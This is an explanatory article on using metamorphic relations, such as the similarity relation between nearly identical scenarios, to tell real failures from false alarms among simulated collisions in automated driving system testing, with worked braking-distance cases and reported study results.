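# Metamorphic relations for separating real failures from false alarms in simulation-based testing of automated driving systems

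## Why is a collision in a driving simulator not always a failure of the driving system?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software and sensors that drive a vehicle in place of a human. Developers test these systems largely in simulators, where a program places the vehicle in traffic and records whether it crashes. Automated test generators produce many such crashes, which include both real failures, where the crash reveals a defect in the driving system, and false alarms, where it doesn't, for instance because no driver could have avoided it. Engineers need a way to tell the two apart without studying every recording. One way is to rerun the test with a small change and check whether the results satisfy a metamorphic relation, a property that should hold between the results of related runs even when nobody knows the correct result of any single run.

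Road tests alone cannot supply enough evidence of safety. *DynNPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that automated vehicles would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that they are 20% safer than human drivers. A simulator can repeat a dangerous situation cheaply and without hurting anyone. It can also run tests in large numbers. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) drew on a collection of more than 32,000 simulated tests of a single lane-keeping function, which is a driver-assistance system rather than a full automated driving system.

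### A simulated test from start to finish

A test begins with a configuration file. *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) splits this file into a static and a dynamic part. The static part specifies the map, the stretch of road, and the start and destination of the ego vehicle, the simulated vehicle that the system under test drives. The dynamic part sets the positions and manoeuvres of the other vehicles, the traffic lights, the weather and the time of day. Together they define the scenario, meaning the road, the starting state and the behaviour of all other road users.

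The simulator builds the scene with a 3D game engine and computes what the vehicle's cameras, lidar (a laser range sensor) and positioning sensors would register there. A software bridge sends these data to the driving system, which processes them as it would on a real road. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual chain of modules. Sensing collects the data, perception identifies lanes, signals and obstacles, planning predicts how the obstacles will move and chooses a path, and control converts the path into steering and braking commands. The bridge carries the commands back to the simulator, which moves the ego vehicle accordingly, and the cycle repeats. Lu and colleagues used steps of 0.1 seconds and runs of at most 30 seconds to test Apollo, an open-source ADS from the Chinese company Baidu that appears in much of this research.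 Common simulators are SVL (also written LGSVL) and CARLA.

In many test generators, the other vehicles follow a fixed script. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) write the input to such a test as (q₀, s₀, s₁, …, sₙ), where q₀ is the starting state of the ego vehicle and sᵢ is the state of everything else at step i. The driving system determines the ego vehicle's later states, q₁ to qₙ. Because the script sets every sᵢ before the run starts, the other vehicles do not react to the ego vehicle, and a car behind it keeps driving even if the ego vehicle stops.

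When two bodies touch, the simulator calls a function and passes it the two bodies and the point of contact. In Lu and colleagues' set-up, the run ends at that instant. The signal therefore shows that contact occurred and where, but not whether the ego vehicle could have braked in time.

### How automated search produces collisions

Nobody can write thousands of varied scenarios by hand, so testers borrow fuzzing from software security, where a tool repeatedly runs a program on altered inputs and saves every input that makes it crash. Hu and colleagues applied fuzzing to driving, with a collision in place of a program crash. Their tool takes a scenario from a queue, alters the dynamic part and runs it. If the ego vehicle reaches a piece of road that no earlier run reached, the tool adds the altered scenario to the queue for further changes. If the vehicle crashes, the tool checks who was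 at fault and saves the relevant cases for a human to investigate. Hu and colleagues added the fault check because reckless driving by others can lead to a crash that the ADS did nothing to cause.

Search-based testing uses a score to decide how to alter scenarios. The score may be the smallest distance between two vehicles during the run, or the time left before they would have collided. *DriveFuzz* (2022) bases its score on driving quality. AV-Fuzzer uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the scenarios that came closest to a crash, mixes their parameters and runs the resulting scenarios. Lu and colleagues gave five such tools 12 hours each, and on average each tool completed about 610 to 970 scenarios per road type.

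A score of this kind steers the search towards collisions that the ego vehicle cannot avoid, because they are the easiest way to bring the distance between two cars to zero. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and another car swerves in two metres ahead of it at 5 m/s. The gap closes at 10 m/s. With Apollo's maximum braking of 8 m/s², the ego vehicle needs a gap of 10² / (2 × 8) = 6.25 metres to slow to the other car's speed, even if it reacts instantly, but it has only two metres. Unless a free lane is alongside, the cars touch after about 0.2 seconds, and the search scores the scenario as a success.

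In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tested a simulated pedestrian crossing with a method that searches for the most likely sequence of events ending in a failure. The search's score drops slightly for each improbable movement or sensor error, and by at least 10,000 points if the run ends without a failure. The score does not depend on how well the car drove. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, the search returned mostly one kind of event, in which the leading car stopped well ahead of the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to it. Such repetition is a separate problem, and *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) also reports little variety among the collisions that AV-Fuzzer found over 100 consecutive search steps.

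### Four sources of false alarms

Some collisions are physically unavoidable. Examples are the cut-in from two metres and a scenario that starts the ego vehicle at full speed just behind a parked lorry. When a test requires more than the vehicle's brakes and engine can deliver, even a sound system fails it, which Li and colleagues call "false rejection". An engineer who receives a report of such a collision has to reconstruct speeds, gaps and braking distances to establish that no manoeuvre would have helped, and ends up with nothing to repair.

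Other collisions happen because another road user drives into the ego vehicle or breaks the rules in front of it. In the common forms that Lu and colleagues describe, a car hits the stationary ego vehicle from behind, cuts in abruptly, or runs a red light at high speed. Some of these collisions are avoidable, because an attentive driver can often stop for a red-light runner who is visible from far away. There are also unavoidable collisions in which the other road user did nothing wrong, as with the lorry in the example above. Li and colleagues gathered counts from earlier studies in which researchers had examined the accidents and assigned a cause to each.

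| Origin of the scenarios | Accidents examined | Not attributable to the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, other cars at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (78.6%) |
| *DriveFuzz* | 31 | 10 (32.3%) |
| Random starting states in CARLA | 104 | 25 (24.0%) |

Much of the wide spread is due to the generator. The measurements of Lu and colleagues are consistent with this, although they also count offences other than collisions, such as crossing a solid line. On a straight road, AV-Fuzzer reported about 246 violations per 12-hour run, and the ego vehicle had caused 14.89% of them. An engineer would have had to read nearly seven reports, on average, to find one that concerned the driving system. The 1,109 accidents in the first row took 240 hours of computing to generate, and the people who diagnosed them by hand found none that the ego vehicle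 had caused.

Simulator artefacts are errors in the virtual world rather than in the driving. Three of the bugs that *DriveFuzz* found were in the CARLA simulator itself. *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that CARLA's collision detector misses some contacts. In one case, the corner of a car knocked over a bicycle and neither registered a collision. This was a missed collision rather than a false alarm, but it shows that the software that reports collisions can be wrong. An artefact can lead engineers to look for a fault in the driving system when the fault is in the simulator. One precaution is to run the same test in more than one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) does this and directs the search towards failures on which the simulators agree.

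Some collisions do not recur when an engineer reruns exactly the same scenario. Software testers call such tests flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of driving tests are flaky, while *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky. Collisions that do not recur are hard to diagnose. They also delay other work because, according to *SensoDat* (2024), a flaky test can fail the automatic build of the software without revealing a bug. For software in general, *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) cites an industrial case study in which developers spent up to 1.28% of their time repairing flaky tests. However, a collision that occurs in one run out of ten may still be a real failure if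 the variation comes from the driving system.

After an engineer accepts a failure report, developers want to turn the failure into regression tests, which they rerun after every change to the software. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes this conversion as still difficult. A false alarm that the engineer mistakes for a real failure wastes this later effort too.

### Avoidability, blame and defect

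Much of the literature does not distinguish between whether a collision could have been avoided, who was to blame for it, and whether the driving system contains a defect that needs repair. In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, Huai, Chen and colleagues explicitly link blame to defects, arguing that a violation for which the driving system bears no responsibility cannot reveal a bug, because no misbehaviour of the system caused it. The practical case for this view is strong, since developers can do little about a simulated driver determined to ram their vehicle.

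A driving system can have a defect even when another driver is to blame for the collision. For example, an ego vehicle might mistake a shadow for an obstacle, brake hard on an open road, and be struck from behind. Huai and colleagues note that in California the driver in front is almost never at fault in a rear-end collision, so the driver behind would be blamed. But the collision would not have happened without the defect in the ego vehicle's perception module. Similarly, a driver who runs a red light is to blame for the resulting collision, but if that driver was visible from far away, a system that failed to brake needs work. Lu and colleagues write that an ADS should behave safely even when other road users break the rules, as long as the situation allows it to avoid a collision.

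Deciding whether the car is to blame may also leave open whether it could have avoided the collision. Corso and colleagues applied a set of formal driving rules to a run in which a pedestrian walks into the side of a slowing car. The car behaves properly under the rules, so it is not to blame, but the rules do not determine whether it would have avoided the collision by stopping earlier.

Whether a collision was avoidable depends on the moment from which it is judged. A car that follows too closely cannot avoid the crash in the last half second, but it could have ten seconds earlier by keeping its distance. The answer also depends on what is expected of a driver. At walking pace, almost any vehicle can stop for a child who runs out between parked cars, but a system that hits the child while travelling at the speed limit is not necessarily defective. That depends on what its specification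 requires. Each method for judging simulated collisions therefore needs a precise definition of "avoidable", and these definitions differ.

### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether a test run passed or failed. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the "test oracle problem" as the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. The problem hardly arises for some faults, such as a text editor crashing, which is wrong whatever the user typed. Barr and colleagues call the detection of such obvious faults an implicit oracle. Fuzzing works well on ordinary software because it can rely on an implicit oracle. Checking for collisions in a driving simulator is less reliable, because a scenario can force a collision on a faultless driver.

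A complete oracle for driving would have to determine, for every scenario, whether a safe course existed. Li and colleagues observe that computing one can be as complex as designing an autopilot. Testers usually fall back on human experts, but experts are slow, and *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* adds that their verdicts on driving tests vary with experience and can be subjective.

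Metamorphic testing, which dates from a 1998 technical report by T. Y. Chen and colleagues, avoids the problem by comparing runs with one another. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, explain it with a program that computes sines. The program returns −0.5365 for sin(12), and few people can say offhand whether that is right. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) is a known identity, so the tester also runs the program on π − 12 and compares the results. The original test is the source run, the altered one is the follow-up run, and the identity is the metamorphic relation. If the two results differ by more than rounding error, the program contains a fault, even though the tester never learned the true value and may not know which result is wrong. Agreement doesn't show that the program is correct, because a program that returned zero for every input would also satisfy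 the identity.

Han and Zhou (2020), in *Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, applied metamorphic testing to simulated collisions and recorded a genuine failure rate of 3.7% for Apollo. They collected collisions with a fuzzer, then filtered them using metamorphic relations. One was the similarity relation, under which nearly identical scenarios should have the same safety outcome. In the sine example, a mismatch exposes a fault even though the tester doesn't know whether either output is correct. In the driving case, the source run has already ended in a collision, and a follow-up run without one suggests that the collision was avoidable.

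## How does comparing similar scenarios show whether a collision was avoidable?

The fuzzer in Han and Zhou's method refreshes the virtual scene frequently, so obstacles can appear and disappear without warning. They call these scenarios "unrealistic" and use them to test how the driving system handles unexpected situations. If a car appears just ahead of the ego vehicle, the two may collide whatever the system does. A fuzzer like this is therefore bound to produce false alarms, which the metamorphic relations are meant to filter out.

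*Testing and Understanding the Robustness of Autonomous Driving Software* (Han, 2023) classes the method as robustness testing, which checks that a system does not behave badly on invalid or unexpected inputs. Positive testing, by contrast, checks that the system meets its specification on expected inputs. It is often difficult to tell whether a robustness test has passed in a very random scenario, Han notes, and a specification is unlikely to cover events such as a lorry suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead.

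Some testers discard such cases. *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2024) leaves out collisions with any object that suddenly appears inside the ego vehicle's safety zone, on the grounds that no driving system is likely to avoid them. This is simple, but the tester has to set the zone's size in advance, and a zone that is too large also excludes collisions that a good system would have avoided. With the similarity relation, testers can instead sort the collisions one by one.

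### The relation and the decision rule

Tang and colleagues' relation is that the ADS should behave similarly in slightly different scenarios. If it doesn't, and one of the scenarios ends in a collision, they regard that collision as avoidable and therefore as a real failure. The reasoning is that a follow-up run without a collision shows that the system can handle almost the same situation. What it did in that run should also have worked in the source run, so not doing it there indicates a defect.

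The following notation is a reconstruction from that description.

- s is a scenario, written as a list of parameters such as the distance at which an obstacle appears and the starting speed of the ego vehicle.
- C(s) is the outcome, with C(s) = 1 if the run ends in a collision and C(s) = 0 if it does not.
- d(s, s′) is the distance between two scenarios, meaning how much their parameters differ.
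- δ is the tolerance, the largest distance at which two scenarios still count as nearly identical.

The similarity relation is then:

if d(s, s′) ≤ δ, then C(s) = C(s′).

To apply the relation, the tester takes a source scenario s that ended in a collision (C(s) = 1) and runs one or more follow-up scenarios s′ within distance δ of s. If at least one ends without a collision (C(s′) = 0), the tester classifies the source collision as avoidable and reports a real failure. If they all end in a collision (C(s′) = 1), the tester classifies the source collision as a false alarm. The notation assumes that repeated runs of the same scenario always end the same way, which is not true of every simulator.

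The distance d has to combine quantities of different kinds. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario by the ego vehicle, its route, global conditions such as weather, and the static and moving objects. Each object has a type, a position and a direction, and moving objects also have a speed. Differences in position and speed can't be compared directly because they have different units. One solution is to divide each difference by the largest change that counts as slight for that parameter, and to take the largest result as d, with δ = 1. If those changes are 0.5 metres for position and 0.2 m/s for speed, a follow-up scenario that shifts an obstacle by 0.4 metres and changes its speed by 0.1 m/s has a distance of 0.8 and is close enough.

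Altering a single parameter is simpler because d is then just the difference in that parameter. Some parameters, however, cannot be changed slightly. For example, Yousefizadeh and colleagues' format stores categories such as the vehicle model as whole numbers, and a car and a motorcycle could have neighbouring numbers without being similar obstacles.

The outcome C(s) also captures less detail than "behaviour", the word Tang and colleagues use. If one run ends with the car bumping the obstacle at walking pace and another ends ten centimetres short of it, the outcomes are opposite even though the car drove almost identically in both. Such pairs are one source of wrong verdicts.

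### The procedure

In practice the tester goes through six steps.

1. Record the collision, including the full scenario, the software version and the point of contact.
2. Choose a parameter that affects the collision, such as the distance at which the obstacle appeared.
3. Change the parameter by no more than the tolerance, ideally once in each direction.
4. Rerun the test with the same driving system, vehicle and simulator settings.
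5. Compare the outcomes.
6. Classify the source collision with the decision rule.

The third step can change more than the tester intends. Suppose a script makes an obstacle appear at a fixed point on the road five seconds into the run. If the tester lowers the ego vehicle's speed by 1 m/s, the car is five metres further back when the obstacle appears, so the gap between them is also five metres longer. Yousefizadeh and colleagues avoid a related problem by storing the positions of objects relative to the ego vehicle, which keeps the scenario consistent when the starting point moves.

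The comparison in the fifth step is usually easy, but a follow-up run can end in a different collision from the source run. For example, the ego vehicle might swerve around the obstacle and hit a parked car. The decision rule counts this as C(s′) = 1, which is reasonable because a different collision doesn't show that the vehicle could have avoided crashing altogether.

None of the steps requires access to the driving system's code. Han and Zhou describe their method as platform-independent and consider it applicable to other automated driving systems and to driver-assistance systems. The follow-up runs add little computing time. In the 12-hour trials by Lu and colleagues, the tools completed a scenario roughly every 45 to 70 seconds, so two follow-up runs would take about two minutes per collision.

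### A broken relation as confirmation

Most metamorphic tests of driving systems start from a run in which nothing went wrong and treat a broken relation as the alarm. Zhang (2025), in *Validating Autonomous Driving*, describes an experiment by Zhou and Sun on Apollo's lidar perception module. They added random lidar points outside the area where the module looks for obstacles. The extra points should not make any obstacle inside the area disappear, but the test revealed new failures in which the module missed obstacles on the roadway, in 2.7% of cases with 10 extra points and 33.5% with 1,000.

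CoCoMEGA, a tool built by Yousefizadeh and colleagues, compares whole driving runs. In one example, the ego vehicle encounters a pedestrian on a clear day, and the follow-up run adds fog. Under the relation, the car should drive more slowly when visibility falls. CoCoMEGA aligns the two runs over time so that a slightly later stop in one does not count as a difference. It then measures how far the relation is broken. Neither run has to end in a collision. The tool searches for many different violations because each may indicate unsafe behaviour that could lead to a crash later. Experts assessed the violations and confirmed that most were real safety risks.

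In *Evaluating Decision Optimality of Autonomous Driving via Metamorphic Testing*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) present Decictor, a tool that looks for poor choices of path. It starts from a scenario in which a person has confirmed that the ego vehicle takes the best path. It adds vehicles or obstacles that leave this path free, so the ego vehicle should still take it. If the vehicle reaches its destination by a different path, Decictor reports a non-optimal decision. In tests of Apollo, it found an average of 46.0 such scenarios from four starting scenarios, while the best of the other tools found 19.7. Decictor excludes any run in which the vehicle fails to complete its task safely, whereas Han and Zhou's filter starts from such a run.

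*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses the same approach. It compares a baseline run with an altered one and reports a violation if the altered run is worse by more than a set threshold, for example in its number of collisions. The comparison provides a signal of inconsistent behaviour "rather than a complete formal oracle".

When the similarity relation serves as a filter, the tester already has an alarm, and a mismatch between similar scenarios confirms it. If the scenarios match, the tester dismisses the collision, whereas in the other tests a match only means there is nothing to report. Dismissing a collision because of a match is weaker than confirming one because of a mismatch, since a driving system that never brakes would collide in every neighbouring scenario and so satisfy the relation.

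Unlike the sine identity, the similarity relation has exceptions, because even a perfect driver has some distance at which the outcome changes from a stop to a collision. Han defines metamorphic relations as necessary properties of the software, so any violation reveals a bug. The sine identity meets this definition because it is a theorem. The similarity relation is closer to what Zhang calls a hypothesised relation, which testers believe because of how they understand the system. A violation of such a relation may reveal a defect or a mistake in that understanding. Zhang reports an apparent anomaly in Apollo's perception and localisation modules that turned out to be the testers' misunderstanding. Han's thesis also uses hypothesised relations, combining them with fuzzing and statistical analysis to study how a driving system behaves in extreme traffic.

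### Two worked cases

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with no free lane beside it when a stationary obstacle appears ahead. A sound driving system reacts after 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s², close to the 6.5 m/s² that *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) assumes in its stopping-distance test. The car travels 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres before braking and 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, so it stops after 26.25 metres. The tester changes only the distance at which the obstacle appears and uses a tolerance of δ = 0.5 metres.

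The ego vehicle hits an obstacle that appears at 12 metres in Case A and at 35 metres in Case B. The tester reruns each scenario with the distance 0.5 metres shorter and then 0.5 metres longer.

| Case | Run | Obstacle appears at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follow-up | 11.5 m | Collision at 13.3 m/s |
| A | Source | 12 m | Collision at 13.1 m/s |
| A | Follow-up | 12.5 m | Collision at 12.8 m/s |
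| B | Follow-up | 34.5 m | Stops 8.25 m short |
| B | Source | 35 m | Collision |
| B | Follow-up | 35.5 m | Stops 9.25 m short |

All three runs in Case A end in a collision, so the relation holds and the tester classifies the source collision as a false alarm. The physics supports this classification, because the car would need 18.75 metres to stop even if it reacted instantly. The half-metre difference between the runs changes the impact speed by only about 0.2 m/s.

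Case B violates the relation because both follow-up runs are clear, so the tester classifies the source collision as avoidable and reports a real failure. If the system braked at 6 m/s² and still hit an obstacle 35 metres away, it must have begun braking more than 1.08 seconds after the obstacle appeared, over twice its usual reaction time. If it reacted on time, it must have braked at less than 4.1 m/s² on average. The engineer can compare the source recording with either follow-up to see whether the perception module briefly lost the obstacle or the planning module commanded too little braking.

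In these two cases the tester could have skipped the follow-up runs and compared 12 and 35 metres with the stopping distance. That requires knowing the system's reaction time and having a formula, which is hard to write when the obstacle moves, the road bends or the ego vehicle could have escaped by steering. Comparing runs, as in Case B, gives the same answer without either.

Case A also shows why the tolerance has to be small. With a tolerance of 15 metres, the tester could have chosen a follow-up run at 27 metres. The car would have stopped 0.75 metres short, and the tester would have classified an unavoidable collision as a real failure.

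If a fuzzer placed obstacles evenly between 0 and 60 metres ahead of the same car, about 44% of them would appear within 26.25 metres. A system that always reacted in 0.5 seconds and braked at 6 m/s² would hit those obstacles and no others, so every collision the fuzzer reported would be a false alarm.

### Harder and easier neighbours

The decision rule treats all neighbouring scenarios alike, but a collision-free run in a harder neighbour is stronger evidence that the original collision was avoidable than a collision-free run in an easier one. The analysis below supports this claim with reasoning rather than experimental results.

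A scenario s′ is strictly harder than a scenario s if every sequence of steering and braking commands that avoids a collision in s′ would also avoid one in s. If the ego vehicle collided in s but not in s′, then by this definition the commands it carried out in s′ would also have avoided a collision in s. The vehicle was physically able to carry out those commands, so the collision in s was avoidable.

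In Case B, the harder neighbour is the run with the obstacle at 34.5 metres, where the car stopped after 26.25 metres. The same commands in the source run, with the obstacle at 35 metres, would have stopped the car at the same point, 8.75 metres short of the obstacle. The obstacle appears at the same moment in both runs, so the system had just as much time to react in the source run.

This argument holds even if the change is large or the driving system behaves inconsistently. A run without a collision at 30 metres would also have proved that the collision at 35 metres was avoidable. Small changes are still useful for diagnosis, because an engineer comparing two nearly identical recordings has fewer differences to rule out.

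A collision-free run in a slightly easier scenario is weaker evidence that the original collision was avoidable. Suppose an obstacle appears at 26 metres, 0.25 metres inside the car's stopping distance. The system reacts and brakes correctly, but the car still hits the obstacle at 1.7 m/s. In a follow-up run with the obstacle at 26.5 metres, the car stops 0.25 metres short of it. Under the decision rule, the first collision is a real failure, even though the system responded the same way in both runs and could not have braked better.

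The tester can often fix this weakness by measuring the gap between the stopped car and the obstacle. If the follow-up run moves a stationary obstacle h metres further away and the car stops g metres short of it, the same commands would have stopped the car g − h metres short in the source run. When g is larger than h, the source collision was avoidable. In Case B, the run at 35.5 metres passes this check, with g = 9.25 and h = 0.5, but the run at 26.5 metres fails it, with g = 0.25 and h = 0.5.

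When follow-up runs end in a collision, the run in the easier scenario is more informative. In Case A, the collision at 11.5 metres adds little, because anyone who suspects that 12 metres was too close would expect the same of 11.5 metres. The collision at 12.5 metres shows that slightly more room did not help. Neither run proves that the source collision was unavoidable, because a collision shows only that one particular response was unsafe, and a better one may have existed. A run without a collision, by contrast, demonstrates a safe manoeuvre.

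Whether a neighbouring scenario is harder depends on which parameter changes. The table applies the argument to some common changes, assuming that other road users follow a fixed script and everything else stays the same.

| Change in the follow-up run | Compared with the source run | What a clear follow-up run shows |
|---|---|---|
| A stationary obstacle appears closer | Harder, if the car avoids it by braking | The source collision was avoidable |
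| The ego vehicle starts faster | Harder, if the car avoids the obstacle by braking | The source collision was avoidable |
| The obstacle covers the same space and more | Harder for every manoeuvre | The source collision was avoidable |
| A stationary obstacle appears further away | Easier | The source collision was avoidable if the room left exceeds the shift |
| The light is better | Same manoeuvres, but easier to see | A safe manoeuvre existed, though perhaps no system could have seen the obstacle in time |
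| A crossing car arrives earlier or later | Neither harder nor easier in general | Possibly only that the two cars missed each other |

The first two rows need the condition about braking because a steering manoeuvre that avoids a nearer obstacle can still hit one farther away. A car that steers around an obstacle at 34.5 metres and returns to its lane immediately behind it might clip the far end of the same obstacle at 35 metres. The car could probably avoid the obstacle there too by staying out of its lane for another half metre, but the follow-up run hasn't demonstrated this.

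Changing the timing is the least reliable way to show whether a collision was avoidable. Suppose the ego vehicle reaches a junction 3.0 seconds into the run and collides with a car that has run a red light and occupies the same spot from 2.8 to 3.3 seconds. In the follow-up run, the other car arrives 0.4 seconds earlier and has left the spot by 2.9 seconds, so the ego vehicle passes behind it without braking. The collision is gone, but the driving system may never have detected the other car in either run. To learn whether the system could have prevented the collision, the tester needs a follow-up run in which the two cars would still collide if the ego vehicle did not react.

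When the parameter has a harder direction, it makes sense to run the harder neighbour first. In Case B, the run at 34.5 metres is enough to decide whether the collision was avoidable, so the tester can skip the run at 35.5 metres. In Case A, the harder run ends in a collision, which doesn't decide this, so the tester also runs the easier neighbour. If that run has no collision, the tester measures the room left before reporting a real failure.

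## What have tests with this method found?

Apollo's developers confirmed the failures that Han and Zhou reported to them, which were some of the 3.7% that the study recorded as genuine. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the developers know their software and could judge the failures without using the relations. Zhang adds that the method exposed critical failures, particularly in Apollo's decision-making, that traditional tests might have missed.

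Han and Zhou's abstract does not give the simulator's name, the number of runs, or how much the follow-up runs differed from the source runs. Later accounts by Zhang and by Yousefizadeh and colleagues do not include these details either. The 3.7% is also hard to interpret because its denominator is unknown.

### Two readings of the 3.7%

If the figure is a share of all collisions, about one collision in 27 was a real failure. Without the filter, an engineer would have had to study about 26 false alarms for each real failure. But the figure might be a share of all simulated scenarios, including those without a collision. The proportion of false alarms would then be unknown, because it depends on how many scenarios ended in a collision.

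The rate of real failures can differ a lot depending on whether it is calculated over all scenarios or only over collisions. The fuzzer in the earlier example placed about 44% of its obstacles too close for the car to stop. If the system also hit avoidable obstacles in 3.7% of all scenarios, about 48% of scenarios would end in a collision, and about 8% of those collisions would be real failures.

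On either reading, the rate depends on the fuzzer as well as on Apollo, as the counts from earlier studies did. The 3.7% is therefore not evidence that Apollo drove better here than in the AV-Fuzzer trials by Lu and colleagues, where it caused 14.89% of the violations.

### When the tester has misunderstood the system

In Han's 2023 thesis, the fuzzer generated more complex and random scenarios than those in earlier work. Han reports that they led to completely different types of failure and revealed unknown bugs. The thesis's abstract contains no new failure rate to compare with the 3.7%. Testers had previously derived relations from traffic flows, and Han extended this approach to constructed maps. A tester could then, for example, change the road and leave the traffic as it was.

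The thesis also uses metamorphic exploration, or testing with the hypothesised relations described earlier. When such a relation fails, the tester first investigates how the system works, and reports a bug only if the expectation was right.

In *Preparing Future SQA Professionals* (2022), Zhang, Pike and colleagues, including Han and Zhou, reported the apparent anomaly in Apollo mentioned earlier. The testers had used data from the two modules to calculate the distance between the ego vehicle and another car, and the results looked wrong. According to Zhang's thesis, someone involved in the project eventually traced the anomaly to a misunderstanding of the system and of the test code. Zhang plots the start times of both modules, and the distances before and after a change to the calculation, so the testers had probably paired positions recorded at different moments. When a car approaches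 a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s, an offset of 0.1 seconds shifts the calculated distance by 1.5 metres.

A misunderstanding can also lead to the wrong verdict on a collision. For example, suppose an emergency-braking function is designed to work only below 60 km/h. At 59 km/h the car stops in front of an obstacle, and at 61 km/h it hits the obstacle without braking. These outcomes violate the similarity relation, and the brakes could probably have prevented the collision, but the software did what its specification required. An engineer would find no bug in the code, although the 60 km/h limit in the specification may well be worth reconsidering.

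Hypothesised relations can still expose many faults. Zhang describes a study in which Zhou and colleagues used three such relations to test Apollo's camera-based obstacle detector. They found many perception failures, with a relatively low false-alarm rate. In these failures, the detector missed or misidentified objects in a video stream, so the false-alarm rate does not apply to collisions.

### Driver-assistance tests at changed speeds

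Other researchers started from official safety tests instead of fuzzed scenes. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) rates new cars for safety, and its test scenarios also exist in simulated form. *Enhancing Euro NCAP Standards with Metamorphic Testing* (2021) reports that a lane-keeping assistant supplied with MATLAB and Simulink, a commercial engineering package, passed all 40 Euro NCAP scenarios. The researchers then applied a relation requiring the assistant to behave the same way after a geometric transformation of the scene, such as a rotation, and immediately found a bug. The MATLAB team confirmed and fixed it.

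Unlike the similarity relation, this relation needs no tolerance, because rotating the entire scene leaves the driving task unchanged. Any difference beyond rounding error therefore comes from a fault in the assistant or the simulator.

Iqbal (2023), in *Metamorphic Testing of Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, looked for collisions by running Euro NCAP tests on roads from OpenStreetMap. None of the three source tests ended in a collision. In follow-up tests at a changed speed, however, the ego vehicle failed to brake and crashed, and the development team confirmed a real issue in the system. According to Zhang, the function under test was emergency braking.

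Here the source run is clear and the follow-up run ends in a collision, the reverse of the order in Han and Zhou's filter. If the follow-up run is faster, the car may have collided because it had too little room. For example, suppose a stationary vehicle comes into view 30 metres ahead of a car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h, 27 metres from 55 km/h and 31.5 metres from 60 km/h, so a collision would reveal a defect at 55 km/h but not at 60 km/h. If the follow-up run is slower, the argument about harder neighbours applies. The clear source run at the higher speed already proves that the collision was avoidable, provided the car avoided the obstacle by braking.

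Iqbal therefore designed a mechanism to check whether the recorded collisions were avoidable, and reports a rate of 5.8%. Iqbal does not explain the mechanism in the study's abstract, but it could be a stopping-distance calculation like the one above, or further runs with smaller changes in speed.

The 5.8% is as ambiguous as Han and Zhou's 3.7%. Zhang reads it as the share of test cases in which the system responded wrongly and collided, which would mean that 58 of every 1,000 tests exposed a fault. Iqbal's wording could also mean the share of recorded collisions that were avoidable. In that case, 942 of every 1,000 collisions were unavoidable and gave no information about the software. Comparing the two percentages can't show which method is better while both denominators are unknown.

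In *Metamorphic Relations for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems and Simulation Platforms*, Iqbal (2024) reports case studies on MATLAB/Simulink, 51Sim-One, and esmini. The tests revealed previously unknown problems in both the simulators and the driver-assistance software, and the vendors confirmed the problems that Iqbal reported. Zhang also used metamorphic testing to find defects in CARLA and in a simulator from the carmaker NIO.

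### Comparing clean and disturbed runs

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*, from July 2026, presents CREAD, a framework that automates the comparison of runs. Its three programs, or agents, exchange results through a shared data store. The first agent uses a language model to write a traffic scenario and choose a disturbance such as fog or darkness. The framework runs the scenario once without the disturbance and once with it. A validator agent compares the two runs, and an orchestrator agent uses the result to select which scenarios to explore further.

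The experiments used HighwayEnv, a lightweight traffic simulator that does not model cameras or lidar. CREAD therefore represents fog or darkness as errors in the ego vehicle's estimates of its position, speed and place in the lane, and in its information about nearby traffic. A fixed set of rules drives the ego vehicle, and each run lasts at most 50 simulation steps.

The validator checks both runs for collisions, near misses and perception faults, which are safety-relevant differences between the actual traffic and what the ego vehicle perceives. The paper does not include the numerical thresholds that define a violation, but the researchers have released the code. They do not regard the validator's signal as a complete oracle.

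The researchers ran three versions of the framework for 50 iterations each in two traffic environments. They counted collisions, near misses, lane departures, speed violations and perception faults as failures.

| Version | Highway: failures per 100 scenarios | Highway: collision rate | Roundabout: failures per 100 scenarios | Roundabout: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agents, sharing results | 52 | 12.98% | 52 | 15.66% |
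| Scenario writer and validator, no sharing | 14 | 1.98% | 58 | 11.45% |
| Scenario writer only | 12 | 0.78% | 38 | 6.78% |

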